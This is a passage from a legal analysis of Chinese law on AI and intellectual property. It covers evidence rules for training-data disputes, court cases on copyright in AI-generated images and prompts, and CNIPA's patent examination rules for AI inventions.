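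Lin should therefore say exactly what she thinks the missing records would show, for instance that the company's crawler saved her heron and that the company trained this version of the model on it. The judge may then treat those facts as established, but can decline to do so if Lin's claim seems far-fetched. Even with those facts established, the judge would still have to compare the pictures and decide whether the company was at fault, and would have no rule that training on the picture was unlawful.

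Cheng calls unequal access to evidence the biggest difficulty in AI disputes, and thinks the rule's value will depend on how firmly courts enforce it. That doubt is justified, because a large company might prefer an adverse inference in one small case to opening its dataset to every illustrator in China. That outcome would satisfy Lin, but the next illustrator would have to start again.

### Lost logs

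The inference works less well if the records do not exist. It is hard to say that a company "refuses" to hand over a crawl list it never kept, so a literal reading would give the most protection to companies that keep the fewest records.

Article 12 closes most of this loophole, because the developer needs the records to support its own defence. If Lin has fourteen close matches from a neutral prompt, and the company can only assert that it never used her picture, the judge will probably believe Lin. Article 3 also makes transparency a factor in judging fault, and under the 2025 national standards companies are expected to record where their data came from. A company without records would struggle to appear careful.

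The reason for the loss should matter. A small developer that deleted routine logs in 2022, before anyone complained, has a much better explanation than one that deleted them after receiving Lin's notice. The second developer would face the presumption in the 2020 rules and possibly a fine. Companies should suspend routine deletion, including of old model versions, as soon as a complaint arrives, because nobody can repeat Lin's test without the version she used.

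### Trade secrets and other companies' data

The company will probably object that its data mixture and training methods are trade secrets. They often are, but that seldom justifies producing nothing. Under the 2020 rules, the court must make people promise confidentiality, or order them to maintain it, before they see such evidence. The court may also limit who sees the evidence, and those who do may use the secrets only for that lawsuit.

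Lin only needs to know whether her heron is in the data, how many copies there are and what the company did with them. A neutral expert could search the dataset on the company's premises and report the answers, and the company could keep everything else confidential.

A list of sources can also expose the company to claims from others. 叶 and colleagues warn that large-scale scraping of a public platform without authorisation may be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the platform's service or free-rides on its data. A crawl list that helps defeat Lin's claim could therefore give a platform evidence for an unfair competition claim. Confidentiality orders reduce this risk, but the company might still choose to settle with Lin.

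### When the provider runs somebody else's model

Suppose Lin had found the heron in a greeting-card app that sends its users' prompts to another company's model. The app's operator is a provider and can be liable, but it has never seen the training data. Under both 安's wording and Li's summary, an owner can bring the prima facie case against either the developer or the provider, but only the developer has a duty to produce training records.

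The app's operator should produce what it has, including the prompts it passed on, the pictures it received, its filters, its replies to complaints and its contract with the developer. It would be unreasonable to infer anything about the dataset from the operator's failure to produce it. But without the dataset, the operator would have no good answer to Lin's evidence that the model had copied her picture. It needs the developer's help, and the best way to secure that help is by contract.

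In *机器学习著作权法定许可的适用基础与规则构建*, Cai Yuanzhen (2024), of Tongji University's law school, proposed that developers should have to filter their data and disclose information about it. Providers would have the duties of an ordinary platform and would also have to make a formal check of the developer's disclosure, confirming that the required information is there without auditing millions of pictures. This seems about right for a greeting-card company. The Interim Measures already point the same way, since the article quoted by 新民周刊 (2025) requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources.

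Lin's simplest course is to sue both companies, so that a developer is present to explain the model, unlike in Guangzhou. If she does not know who the developer is, she can ask the court to obtain the contract from the app's operator. Chinese courts can also collect evidence from organisations that are not parties to the case. This is much less useful if the developer is abroad, or if the model is a free download from people who never published their data.

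### Why data sources matter while training is undecided

Requiring a developer to reveal its training data is useful even though the Court has not decided whether training on unlicensed works infringes. If the heron was in the dataset, Lin has proved access, and the company can no longer argue that its model produced the same bird independently. The source of the data is also one of Article 12's factors, and Li Zonghui used it as his standard for judging infringement in the Shanghai Securities News interview.

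Li Zonghui's approach works best when the developer can point to a lawful source. He lists several, each documented differently. A contract with a collective management organisation identifies the members' works it covers. Authors use Creative Commons licences to allow certain uses in advance, on conditions the developer has to follow. A platform that offers users discounts or extra features in return for their data needs proof that they knew of the bargain and could refuse it. He also mentions Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, launched in February 2026, where AI companies can buy licences on terms that publishers display.

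A licensor can license only the rights it holds. Fu Gang made this point to Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu about a reported plan by Apple to pay news publishers whenever its assistant Siri used their work. If a publisher's own rights are defective, or the licence does not fully cover the use, Apple may still infringe. If our company bought the heron image from an image library to which Lin had never given it, the purchase would be some evidence of care but would not be permission from Lin.

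Because the question about training is still open, an honest crawl list could hurt the developer. It may prove that the company copied the heron picture, and a court that regards saving a picture in a dataset as reproduction could find infringement on that basis alone. But if the company withholds the list, it risks the adverse inference. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to concede that the picture was in the data and argue only about the output. That concession would help Lin almost as much as the records would.

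### Technical experts and fabricated evidence

Articles 17 to 19 are the Court's procedural rules for AI cases. Article 17 requires judges to give guidance on evidence. For Lin, who may not have a specialist lawyer, this could be as simple as a judge telling her before the hearing that the seeds and the unsuccessful pictures are missing from her file.

The article also names four kinds of people who can help with technical questions, according to People's Court Daily. In general Chinese procedure they have quite different roles:

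- A people's assessor is a citizen who sits with the judges, and the court can choose one with relevant knowledge.
- An appraiser examines a technical question and gives an opinion that counts as evidence. The neutral search of the dataset would suit an appraiser.
- An expert assistant works for one party and can challenge the appraiser's opinion in court. Judges treat what the assistant says as that party's own statement.
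- A technical investigator works for the court and explains the technology to the judges, but has no vote.

Lin can probably afford an expert assistant for a day at most, while the company employs the people who built the model. The court's investigator is therefore likely to matter more to her than to the company. A good investigator would ask whether the company had searched for resized copies, which Lin might not think to ask.

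The remaining procedural rules cover the examination of evidence and the abuse of AI in litigation. According to Zhao, people who use AI to fabricate evidence or invent a lawsuit can be fined, detained or, in serious cases, prosecuted. Either side in Lin's case could fabricate evidence. Lin could upload her drawing, obtain a near-copy and claim that she had typed only five words. The company could use a chatbot to quickly generate two years of plausible training logs.

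Each side's records can be used to check the other's. The company's server should have stored Lin's real prompt and any picture she uploaded. Genuine training logs should match invoices for computing time, file dates and the model's behaviour. A judge who has doubts can ask an appraiser to compare them.

The heron pictures are AI-generated evidence, but this is harmless because they are the subject of the dispute. Lin only has to say plainly how she made them. Separately, People's Court Daily reports that a party that uses AI to prepare its filings must disclose this truthfully and make sure the contents are accurate. Zhao adds that this includes checking every statute, interpretation and case cited. A lawyer who submitted an invented precedent in Lin's case could not use the chatbot's error as an excuse.

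### How Lin's case might end

Suppose the company produces its records, which show that its crawler saved the heron from Lin's website in 2022 and that thirty reposted copies remained in the data because nobody had removed duplicates. The company has no licence. Four other companies' models do not draw a cracked lantern when given the same prompt. Lin sent her notice in March, and the company did nothing until the court papers arrived in June.

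Lin would very probably win her claim over the output. The records prove access, the fourteen pictures preserve her original details, and the company failed to take cheap precautions before or after her notice. The court would order it to stop generating the heron and would award damages, perhaps modest ones if she could not prove her loss. It could decide this without ruling on training.

The result is less certain if a neutral expert searches carefully and finds no copy of the heron. Lin still has her fourteen pictures, which might lead a judge to suspect that the search missed something. But a civil claimant in China normally has to prove facts to a high probability. If the judge cannot tell whether the model copied the bird or produced it independently, Lin should lose, because Article 12 required the company to produce evidence but did not shift the burden of proof to it.

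### Records worth keeping

Most of these records are easy to make at the time but impossible to recreate later. Zhao, a partner at Rimon Law, advises companies to document where their training data came from and how they developed the model, but adds that such documents will not settle the underlying copyright questions. Given Fu Gang's warning about licences, companies should keep the supplier's proof of its rights along with the contract. Wang Hua distinguishes platforms that only answer a customer from those that train on the customer's uploads, so a provider should be able to prove which it does.

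The lawyer You Yunting (2026), writing in *最高院出台新规*, recommends that publishers of open-source models provide a much fuller statement than the usual disclaimer, covering the model's functions, intended and prohibited uses, limits, known risks and a way to report flaws. Publishers should keep a dated copy of each version, since a court will want to know what users could read at the time.

Foreign companies need to prepare too. *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* (Jones Day, 2026) describes the Opinions as critical guidance for global companies. A developer with English logs will have to supply Chinese translations, which takes time if the logs are long.

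In the table, the rows for owners and users follow from Li Jian's tests, and the row for providers that use an outside model follows from Cai Yuanzhen's proposal. The other rows apply the lawyers' advice.

| Role | Records to keep | What they help to prove | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright owner | Signed and dated originals; full record of every test, including failures; notices sent | Ownership, the origin of the image, similarity, and when the company knew | Li Jian, in Beijing Youth Daily |
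| Developer | Source of each dataset; training and filtering records for each model version | Whether the work was in the data, and how careful the developer was | Zhao |
| Developer with licensed data | Contracts, the supplier's proof of its rights, and the uses covered | That the permission was valid and wide enough | Fu Gang, in Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu |
| Provider | Filters and the dates of changes; complaints and replies; whether it stores uploads or trains on them | Necessary measures, and the provider's part in making the image | Zhao; Wang Hua, in 时 |
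| Provider with an outside model | The developer's disclosure; a contractual promise to supply evidence; the model version in use | Care in choosing the supplier | Cai Yuanzhen |
| Open-source publisher | Dated copies of the published functions, limits, risks and prohibited uses | Disclosure that may relieve it of liability | You Yunting |
| User | Prompts, uploaded pictures and later edits | Whether the user knew of the earlier work | Li Jian, in Beijing Youth Daily |

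## Can AI output be a copyright work? The second question left open

Lin could prove that the heron was hers because she had drawn it by hand and kept the sketches. Someone who makes a picture with an image generator must first show that the picture is a copyright work. The Supreme People's Court left this question open too, so for now the answers come from a handful of lower-court judgments. The early ones favoured people who had used AI, but from 2025 several claimants lost, mostly because they could not prove what they had contributed.

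### The portrait in Li v. Liu

On 24 February 2023 Li Yunkai used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk. He chose a model, typed prompts describing the picture and negative prompts listing what to exclude, and set the parameters. According to Zhang Jinping, the prompts included "Japanese idol" and "cool pose", and the negative prompts included "painting" and "cartoon". The software produced one picture at a time, and Li changed his prompts three times after seeing the first result.

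Li posted the portrait on Xiaohongshu two days later. In March a woman surnamed Liu cropped out his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article on Baijiahao, a publishing platform. Li sued her in the Beijing Internet Court.

On 27 November 2023 the court held that the portrait was a work of fine art and that Li was its author. According to the court's 2025 collection of AI cases, the picture was an intellectual achievement because Li had put thought into it, from the first conception to the choice of the final version. It was original because it differed recognisably from earlier works and reflected his choices and taste. He had designed the figure through the prompts and the composition through the parameters, then corrected the results. The model could not be the author because the Copyright Law recognises only people and organisations as authors.

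The court admitted that Li's prompts had not specified the exact lines and colours that Stable Diffusion drew. It compared him to someone taking a picture with a smartphone, who still gets copyright if the photograph shows original input, however much of the work the phone does.

The judges also tried the software in court and found that changing a single prompt or parameter changed the picture. Zhu Ge, the judge in charge of the case, later said that different people design different prompts and get different results, and that these differences can reflect human creativity. The experiment is weaker evidence of that creativity than it looks, because if changing one word produces a different face, the picture depends on a process the user cannot foresee as well as on the user's choices.

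Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan for infringing Li's right to be named as author and his right of communication through information networks. Li had asked for 5,000 yuan, according to Cao Bo (2026) in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*. Neither side appealed, and Li gave up the money, telling Huanqiu that he cared more about the standard the court had set. Judge Zhu stressed that courts must still assess each picture separately.

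### "Companion Heart" and a picture in Wuhan

The Changshu People's Court in Jiangsu province followed Li v. Liu in a 2024 case about "Companion Heart" (*Ban Xin*), a picture made with Midjourney, another image generator. A property developer had used the picture without permission. According to LeanWill, the claimant proved that he had designed his prompts and revised them repeatedly, adjusted the parameters and selected from several rounds of pictures. The court held that this was enough to make him the author.

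Zhang quotes an interview in which the creator said that, to a beginner, using Midjourney feels like opening a mystery box. He said he used to need 80 to 100 rounds to get a picture he liked, but with practice he came to need 30 to 50, and sometimes about a dozen. This drop is better evidence of control than the total number of rounds, because practice would not help if the results were pure luck.

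In another 2024 case, a court in Wuhan's East Lake High-Tech zone looked more closely at how the prompts related to the picture. The claimant produced the prompts, the parameters and evidence of the whole process. The court found that the prompts corresponded to the picture's elements and effects, a relationship it called "mapping", and recognised the claimant's copyright. This usefully refines Li v. Liu, because a user can make many choices that have no visible effect on the picture.

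### The butterfly chairs

*A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a post by lawyers at DLA Piper, describes a dispute over children's chairs. A designer in Jiangsu used Midjourney to create pictures of three butterfly-shaped chairs with a jelly-like texture, in pink, blue and orange. She published the pictures and her prompts on Xiaohongshu, hoping to interest furniture makers. One of the four later defendants asked about a licence on behalf of the other three, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her prompts to help generate similar designs in Midjourney, modified them over several rounds, and made and sold the chairs.

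She asked for 200,000 yuan and an order to stop production and destroy the stock. The Zhangjiagang People's Court dismissed her claim in spring 2025, and the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision.

The Zhangjiagang court accepted that AI output can be a work if a person contributes original thought and uses the AI as a tool. But it required the claimant to document the process and show distinctive choices that altered the first output, such as refined prompts or adjusted parameters. The designer had no such records. When she tried to recreate the pictures with almost the same prompts, Midjourney produced noticeably different chairs, and she acknowledged that its results were partly random.

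The court took the differences as a sign that the designs did not express her own choices. The differences alone are weak evidence of that, because Midjourney normally starts each picture from new random noise, and a street photographer cannot take the same picture twice either. Comparing the attempts is more useful for separating the designer's contribution from the software's. Features that appear in every attempt, presumably the butterfly shape and the jelly texture, probably come from the prompt, while the software supplied those that change. The designer could therefore trace little more to herself than the idea of a jelly butterfly chair, and copyright does not protect ideas. The defendants had done more of the repeated modification that the court was looking for than she had.

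Technology's Legal Edge argues that the courts applied the same principle in this case as in the earlier ones and reached different results because the facts differed. Li and the creator of "Companion Heart" had worked in rounds, whereas the designer claimed copyright in what Midjourney produced from a single set of prompts. The post concludes that a first output is highly unlikely to get protection in China. This fits the judgments, although the requirement to document the process is new and affects anyone who works quickly and saves only the final picture.

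### The cat pendant

On 16 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided Li v. Liu, announced that it had rejected a claim by Zhou for lack of such records. The judgment had already been upheld on appeal. Zhou claimed to have created a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" while working with a Beijing technology company, and to have shared it in a WeChat group. The company used the picture in promotions on several platforms, and Zhou sued.

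The company replied that both sides had chosen the material and written the prompts, and that Zhou could not prove how the picture was made. Zhou had no original prompts or generation records and offered a simulation made during the lawsuit. National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) explains that this failed because Zhou had used a software function that describes an existing picture, so the "prompts" came from the picture. Anyone could have produced the same evidence from a picture found online. Linklaters adds that the court found the re-creations were not sufficiently consistent and comparable with the original process.

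Judge Wang Yanjie said that the burden of proof is essentially the same as for traditional works, and that whoever claims a right must prove it. But generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so the court has to look harder for the human contribution. In practice this puts AI users at a disadvantage, because a painter can normally rely on a signature, while an AI user whose authorship is disputed has to explain the idea, the instructions, and how they selected and changed the results.

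LeanWill describes the cases as a shift from accepting basic human selection and direction to demanding verifiable and substantive creative control. The Beijing Internet Court does not seem to think it has changed its position, since it included Li v. Liu in the collection it dated 10 September 2025, six days before it announced the pendant decision. Li would probably still win today, because the court could follow each step of his work. Courts have become stricter mainly about what they will accept without documents.

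### Prompts as literary works

According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts*, the Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court considered on 6 November 2025 whether the prompts themselves could be works, in a case between a cultural company from Chengdu and an information technology company from Shanghai. In 2022 the claimant had written six sets of English prompts asking Midjourney for jellyfish, butterflies, gem trees, mushrooms and koi in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha, laid out like pages of a hand-drawn encyclopedia on papyrus.

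The claimant later found nearly identical pictures on the defendants' Xiaohongshu account, and identical prompts under another Midjourney account. It argued that its prompts were literary works, comparable to a screenplay or a stage design document. The defendants called the prompts lists of common terms, denied controlling the other account, and said Midjourney's terms of service let other users reuse prompts.

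National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim. The prompts were unordered lists of ordinary artistic terms, without grammar, narrative or individual expression, and amounted to ideas for pictures. The claimant had also failed to prove that the defendants controlled the account with the matching prompts, so it would have lost even if the prompts had been works. The court worried that protecting short keyword lists would restrict the free use of language and hold back AI innovation.

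The ruling does not rule out copyright in better-written prompts. Huangpu judge Hu Guyue criticised the keywords for lacking a logical connection, and the report in Huanqiu adds that a prompt may qualify if it shows the author's own choices in a complete and coherent expression. A page of carefully written description could meet that standard. Copyright in the description would protect its wording but would not automatically extend to a picture somebody made from it.

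LeanWill lists this judgment among the stricter decisions on AI output, but the claimant had sued over the text, so the court did not have to decide whether the Mucha-style pictures were works. Its reasoning still makes picture claims harder, because if a list of visual features is only an idea, a user who only submitted such a list contributed no expression to the picture. The user needs to have done more, and courts in the early cases found that further contribution in the rounds of correction.

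### The commentary's three conditions

As 安 reports, the official commentary derives three conditions for a work from Article 3 of the Copyright Law: a human created it, it is original, and it has some form of expression. A finished picture easily meets the last condition. The argument is about the other two, especially what counts as creating.

The regulations implementing the Copyright Law define creation as intellectual activity that "directly" produces a work. They exclude organising somebody else's creation, giving advice and supplying materials. Someone who tells a painter "more dusk, less cartoon" is giving advice. Courts and scholars disagree about whether someone who types the same words into Stable Diffusion is also only giving advice or is using a tool to create directly.

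The drafters said they made no rule because scholars and practitioners were far from agreement and no country had yet set a rule on whether AI output can be copyrighted. The disagreement is real, but the claim about other countries is too broad. Zhang mentions that Britain created a category of "computer-generated works" in 1988, and the US Copyright Office published detailed guidance in 2023 and 2025. The drafters could fairly answer that the British provision long predates generative AI and that the American guidance is not legislation.

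### How much control makes an author

Zhang now defends copyright for some AI output, though he argued in 2023 that there was no good case for it. He begins by comparing AI output to photographs, the comparison that persuaded the court in Li v. Liu. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. Sarony had arranged the pose, costume, draperies and light, and the camera had mechanically recorded his arrangement.

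An AI user's prompt arranges nothing visible, and an image generator does not record mechanically as a camera does. Zhang therefore replaces mechanical recording with something the user must achieve and prove:

1. **Conception.** The prompts must select and arrange the key expressive elements, such as the subject, the colours and the particular look of a figure. They need not specify every detail.
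2. **Controlled fixation.** The user must make reasonable efforts to get those elements into the output, and so be the effective cause of their appearing there.
3. **Creation records.** The user must be able to show how this happened.

A single prompt, however detailed, fails the second condition because nobody can tell whether the first output came from the user's conception or from chance. Copyright would cover only the elements the user controlled, so anyone could copy an unplanned bird in the background. Mass-produced output would not qualify either. Zhang worries about "copyright trolls" who generate thousands of pictures, spread them online and sue whoever uses them.

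One objection is that the Berne Convention bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities. Zhang replies that copyright still arises automatically and that the records only prove it. That is correct, but for a creator without records the practical result is almost the same.

His proposal for judging infringement is less convincing. If both sides used AI and the pictures are similar but not identical, he would have people skilled in prompting compare the prompts as well as the pictures. But a copier could upload the claimant's picture and ask for a slight variation, without using a similar prompt. Courts would do better to use the records to identify what the claimant contributed, and then look for it in the defendant's picture.

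In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), Wan Yong and Li Yalan of Renmin University argue against copyright for pictures made only by prompting. They compare a longer prompt to a more specific food order, which does not make the customer the cook. They also quote a comparison with picking up leaves, in which a person who throws away one leaf after another until finding a good one has still not made a leaf.

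They also rely on the order of events. The user chooses the prompt, the AI determines the picture, and the user then decides whether to keep it. Since the picture already exists by the last step, keeping it is no more creative than a publisher's decision to print a book. Someone who tells a painter what to paint can be the author if the painter follows every instruction and adds nothing, but an image generator always determines some details that the instructions leave open.

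This is a strong argument against a claim like the chair designer's. It is weaker when the user rejects a picture for a reason and changes the instructions to match, because that decision shapes the next picture. Wan and Li answer that every new round builds on a base the machine drew. But some tools now let the user change only a marked area, and an artist who corrects a face twenty times this way is doing something quite different from sorting through leaves.

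Wan and Li think that the more autonomous an AI becomes, the weaker the user's claim is. Their argument doesn't separate a model's autonomy from how well it follows instructions. A more capable model may make more decisions by itself but also follow a precise correction more faithfully. They accept that AI products differ in how well they carry out instructions, and that exceptional cases may need separate treatment. They also accept that manual changes to lines, colours or composition, for instance in Photoshop, can be creative.

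The American position is close to theirs. The US Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although Jason Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts to make it. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had selected and combined many AI-generated fragments into one composition. Li's portrait, which he made entirely with prompts and settings, would probably not have qualified for copyright in the United States. Even after the stricter judgments, Chinese courts remain more willing to protect the work of someone who can document how they made it.

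### Cao Bo's case against protection

Cao Bo, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, considers how protection would affect culture as a whole, not just the individual user. Human authors already get nothing when developers train models on their works, and Cao thinks it would be perverse to reward people who type short descriptions into those models. Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, so protection would also create an enormous number of new rights. Anyone who wanted to use a picture might have to find out whether someone owned the copyright.

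Cao expects platforms to benefit most, since they could use their user agreements to take over the copyright in everything customers generate with built-in tools. If China protected AI output while other countries refused, people from those countries could claim rights in China that they did not have at home.

The concern about platforms is persuasive, because a company that already controls distribution would gain a cheap and unlimited supply of works. The predicted flood is less certain. Under the recent judgments, someone who generates a thousand pictures holds no copyright in them without proof of a creative process. This should deter lawsuits, but it may not stop people from sending threatening letters.

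Cao would still protect a compilation. Someone who selects and arranges AI pictures in an original way would have copyright in the arrangement but not in the individual pictures. Others could use the compilation for a set fee, unless the owner had declared otherwise when publishing it. This would suit an illustrated guide or a collage, but would do little for a company that has invested only in a single mascot.

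### Records that support a claim

A company that wants copyright in an AI-assisted picture should expect a judge to be sympathetic but to require evidence. Judge Wang advises creators to "leave traces of the process", such as prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selection and modification. The table is based on this advice and the reasoning in the cases.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Its limit |
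|---|---|---|
| Sketches and drafts made before using AI | The person's own conception; a sketch may itself be a work | The sketch protects the final picture only where it is still recognisable |
| Every version of the prompt, with its date and the pictures it produced | How each change affected the result | Prompts reconstructed later carry almost no weight |
| Seed, model version and settings | That these instructions really produced this picture | They show origin, not creativity |
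| Rejected pictures, with short reasons | That the person was working towards a particular result | Choosing alone may not count as creating |
| Layered files showing manual edits | Human expression in its clearest form | Copyright may cover only the edited parts |

Manual edits are the safest way to support a copyright claim, because even Wan and Li accept that they can be creative. Redrawing part of an image by hand may strengthen a claim more than writing many more prompts. The edits should change the expression itself, for example by reshaping a figure or recomposing a scene, since a minor correction such as removing a speck of dust is unlikely to be enough.

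Companies should save these files automatically as they work. Linklaters sees the Beijing court's advice as a reason for AI platforms to add tools that preserve prompts and successive versions. A company should still export its own copy, since it may lose access to its platform account.

The chair designer could have used this approach by drawing a chair by hand, uploading the drawing and correcting the wings over several rounds. The drawing would have been a work before Midjourney produced anything, and she could have shown which of its features survived in the final design.

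Courts do not require evidence that a user could not have. In another case in the Beijing Internet Court's collection, a platform hid a user's post of about 200 characters because its software had classified the text as AI-generated. The court said that a user should normally offer initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, originals or source files. But this user had written the post on the spot and had no drafts, so the court required the platform to explain its software's finding, and the platform lost. The same argument is unlikely to help an advertising agency that spent three weeks on a mascot, because the agency would be expected to have drafts.

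Good records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Zhang points out that they show who caused an infringement as well as who created a work.

### If copyright fails

A contract is the simplest substitute, because two companies can agree on who may use a picture whether or not it is a copyright work. Zhou and the technology company could have settled this before they began working together. Before discussing a licence, the chair designer could have asked for a written promise not to make her chairs. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't help against a stranger who copies the picture from a website.

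A company can protect its prompts and working methods as trade secrets if they have commercial value and it takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The chair designer gave up this protection when she published her prompts. The Huangpu claimant found the matching prompts by searching Midjourney, so a company should check who can see its prompts before it treats them as secret. It can also consider registering a trade mark or a design for a logo or a product, and it should apply for a design patent before showing the product to the public.

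Wan and Li recommend unfair competition law as the main protection for now, and note that claimants usually plead it alongside copyright. The Hangzhou appeal court rejected the unfair competition claim over Ultraman because copyright law already dealt with the conduct, but that reason does not apply to a picture that is not a work. A claimant would still have to explain why a competitor may not copy something that copyright law does not protect. Copying alone should not be enough, but the case would be stronger if the competitor had misled customers or abused a business negotiation. The chair designer's best argument was probably that the defendants had asked for a licence, failed to get one and gone ahead anyway.

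In the longer term the legislature could create a neighbouring right. Chinese law gives such rights to performers, record producers and broadcasters; they are shorter and narrower than copyright and do not require originality. Wan and Li see an obstacle, because these rights reward people for bringing existing works to the public, and an AI picture does not usually present any particular earlier work. They would wait for unfair competition cases to show which uses need controlling and for how long.

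## Patents: which AI inventions and algorithms qualify, and who is the inventor

In Article 14 of the Opinions, the Supreme People's Court addressed which AI-related inventions can be patented and how much an applicant has to disclose. It also answered whether an AI-generated invention can have an inventor, though it left open whether an AI picture can have an author. The Court's release lists the patentability of AI inventions among the points it clarified by applying existing law. The Court had more existing law to apply here than in copyright, which arises automatically, because the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) has to examine every application for an invention patent and so already had working rules for AI.

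A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Patentable subject matter is the kind of thing a patent can cover, such as a machine or a chemical process but not a theorem. An invention has an inventive step if it would not have been obvious to an ordinary skilled person in the field who knew all the prior art, meaning everything already public. Sufficient disclosure means the application explains the invention well enough for the same skilled person to carry it out. The inventor is the person who contributed creatively to the invention, and is often not the owner, because employers normally own what their staff invent at work.

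CNIPA sets out its rules on AI in the Examination Guidelines, which its examiners follow, and in trial guidelines for applicants, *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）*, which it published in December 2024. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* translates the revision of the Examination Guidelines that took effect on 1 January 2026. CNIPA's answers to common questions, which accompany the trial guidelines, describe them as an explanation of existing policy. If CNIPA refuses an application, the applicant can ask it to re-examine the case and then sue in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Article 14 sets out what judges should look for in such cases, and it follows CNIPA's approach so closely that they will seldom have reason to reject the agency's legal test.

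### When an algorithm counts as a technical solution

安 reports that Article 14 requires courts to accept an AI-related invention as patentable subject matter if it uses technical means that follow natural laws, solves a technical problem, and achieves a technical effect that accords with natural laws. This is nearly the same test that CNIPA applies under Article 2 of the Patent Law. Article 25 of the same law excludes rules and methods for mental activities, which include pure mathematics.

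Every AI algorithm is mathematics, so whether one qualifies for a patent depends largely on how the applicant words the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. CNIPA's trial guidelines use the example of a loss function, a formula that measures how far a model's answers are from the correct ones. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. If a researcher found a loss function that sped up training, CNIPA would refuse a claim to training a general neural network with it, because the claim contains only mathematics.

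If the researcher added a computer with a memory and a processor to the claim, CNIPA would still refuse it, because the hardware only stores and runs the algorithm and CNIPA does not regard more efficient training as a technical effect by itself. But a claim to a method of classifying images with a network trained using the same mathematics can pass if a skilled person can see how the steps help the network recognise objects. Images are data with a definite technical meaning, and recognising what is in them is a technical problem.

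An algorithm can also qualify if it is closely linked to hardware. One of CNIPA's examples is a method of shrinking a neural network to run on a memristor accelerator, a chip that stores numbers as electrical resistance. The method removes parts of the network in blocks that match the size of the chip's arrays. It then rounds the remaining weights to powers of two, such as 0.25 or 0.5, so the chip needs fewer of the components that use a lot of power. CNIPA treats the algorithm as a technical solution because the applicant designed it around the limits of a particular kind of chip.

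An invention can qualify without changing the hardware. CNIPA also accepts a training method that estimates how long a dataset would take on one processor and on several, then picks the faster arrangement. Both this method and the refused loss function save training time, but the method does so by allocating the computer's resources, while the loss function would save time on any computer.

For models that make predictions from data, the test is whether the relationship they find follows natural laws. CNIPA accepts a method of predicting food safety risks from dated records of ingredients and contaminants, because microbes multiply and ingredients react over time. It rejects a neural network that predicts a region's economic index from economic and electricity data, because the relationship follows economic laws. A forecast of electricity demand from temperatures and prices would fall between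 the two. The trial guidelines exclude relationships governed *only* by economic or social laws, so an applicant could argue that the physical effect of cold weather on heating is enough.

In China, the more general an AI advance is, the less of it a patent can protect. For example, LoRA, the method from the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. A claim to doing this in any neural network would very probably fail as mathematics. A claim to adapting an image generator this way would have a much better chance, but it would not stop a competitor from using the method on a speech model. This limit is reasonable because one patent on a general mathematical method could block research in every field that uses it.

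CNIPA's revised Examination Guidelines require examiners to consider all the features of a claim together, including algorithmic ones, and not simply separate the technical features from the rest.

### Moving a known algorithm to a new task

Neither 安 nor People's Court Daily reports any test for inventive step in Article 14, so judges would have to work from the Patent Law with CNIPA's examples as a guide. The examples matter a great deal because many AI applications apply a known type of model to something new.

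In one example in the revised Examination Guidelines, CNIPA finds no inventive step in training a model to count ships in pictures of the sea. An earlier document had already described counting fruit on a tree by the same steps: marking the position and edges of each object, dividing the pictures into training and test sets, and training the model. Although ships and fruit look very different, the applicant had not changed the training or the model to deal with the difference.

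Another applicant's model grades scrap steel by size from photographs of jumbled heaps. An earlier model identified types of scrap with a convolutional neural network, which analyses an image by passing small filters over it. To grade by size, the new model also had to determine the shape and thickness of overlapping pieces, so the applicant changed the number and arrangement of its layers to extract colours, edges and textures. CNIPA accepts these changes as inventive because they made the grading more accurate and no earlier document suggested them.

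Under the trial guidelines, an applicant who moves a model to a new setting can also succeed by showing that the move required overcoming a technical difficulty or produced an unexpected technical effect. An applicant using a model to count ships might therefore have won by adapting it to glare and waves, if the claims included the adaptation.

AI also raises a harder problem for inventive step, because the ordinary skilled person may soon be able to ask a model for the answer. In *AIGC對發明人認定標準的挑戰與應對* (2025), Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin argue that generative AI has made the present standard ineffective by making ordinary practitioners more capable. They would raise the level of skill the law assumes, so that an invention has to be further from what was already known. They would also lower the threshold for a person to count as an inventor, so that people could still hold patents on inventions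 to which AI contributed most.

The first proposal seems right where capable models are in ordinary use. If any engineer can get a design by describing the problem to a model in one sentence, a patent on that design rewards only being the first to ask. But an examiner would need to know what the models available before the filing date could do, which may be difficult to test because developers withdraw old versions. The second proposal is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which keeps the existing requirement of a creative contribution.

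### Illegal and immoral inventions

Article 14 excludes inventions that violate the law or social morality or harm the public interest. This exclusion comes from Article 5 of the Patent Law. Since January 2026, the Examination Guidelines have expressly applied it to how an AI invention collects and labels data, sets rules and makes recommendations.

In CNIPA's first example, a shopping mall puts cameras on its mattress displays, identifies customers by their faces and analyses which mattresses they like. The Personal Information Protection Law allows such cameras in public places only when public safety requires them, and allows the images to be used for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. The system plainly works without customers' knowledge, and the applicant has not shown that the collection is lawful. CNIPA therefore refuses the patent, although face recognition is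 technically patentable. An applicant who made separate consent a step in the claimed method would have a better case, but would still have to justify installing the cameras.

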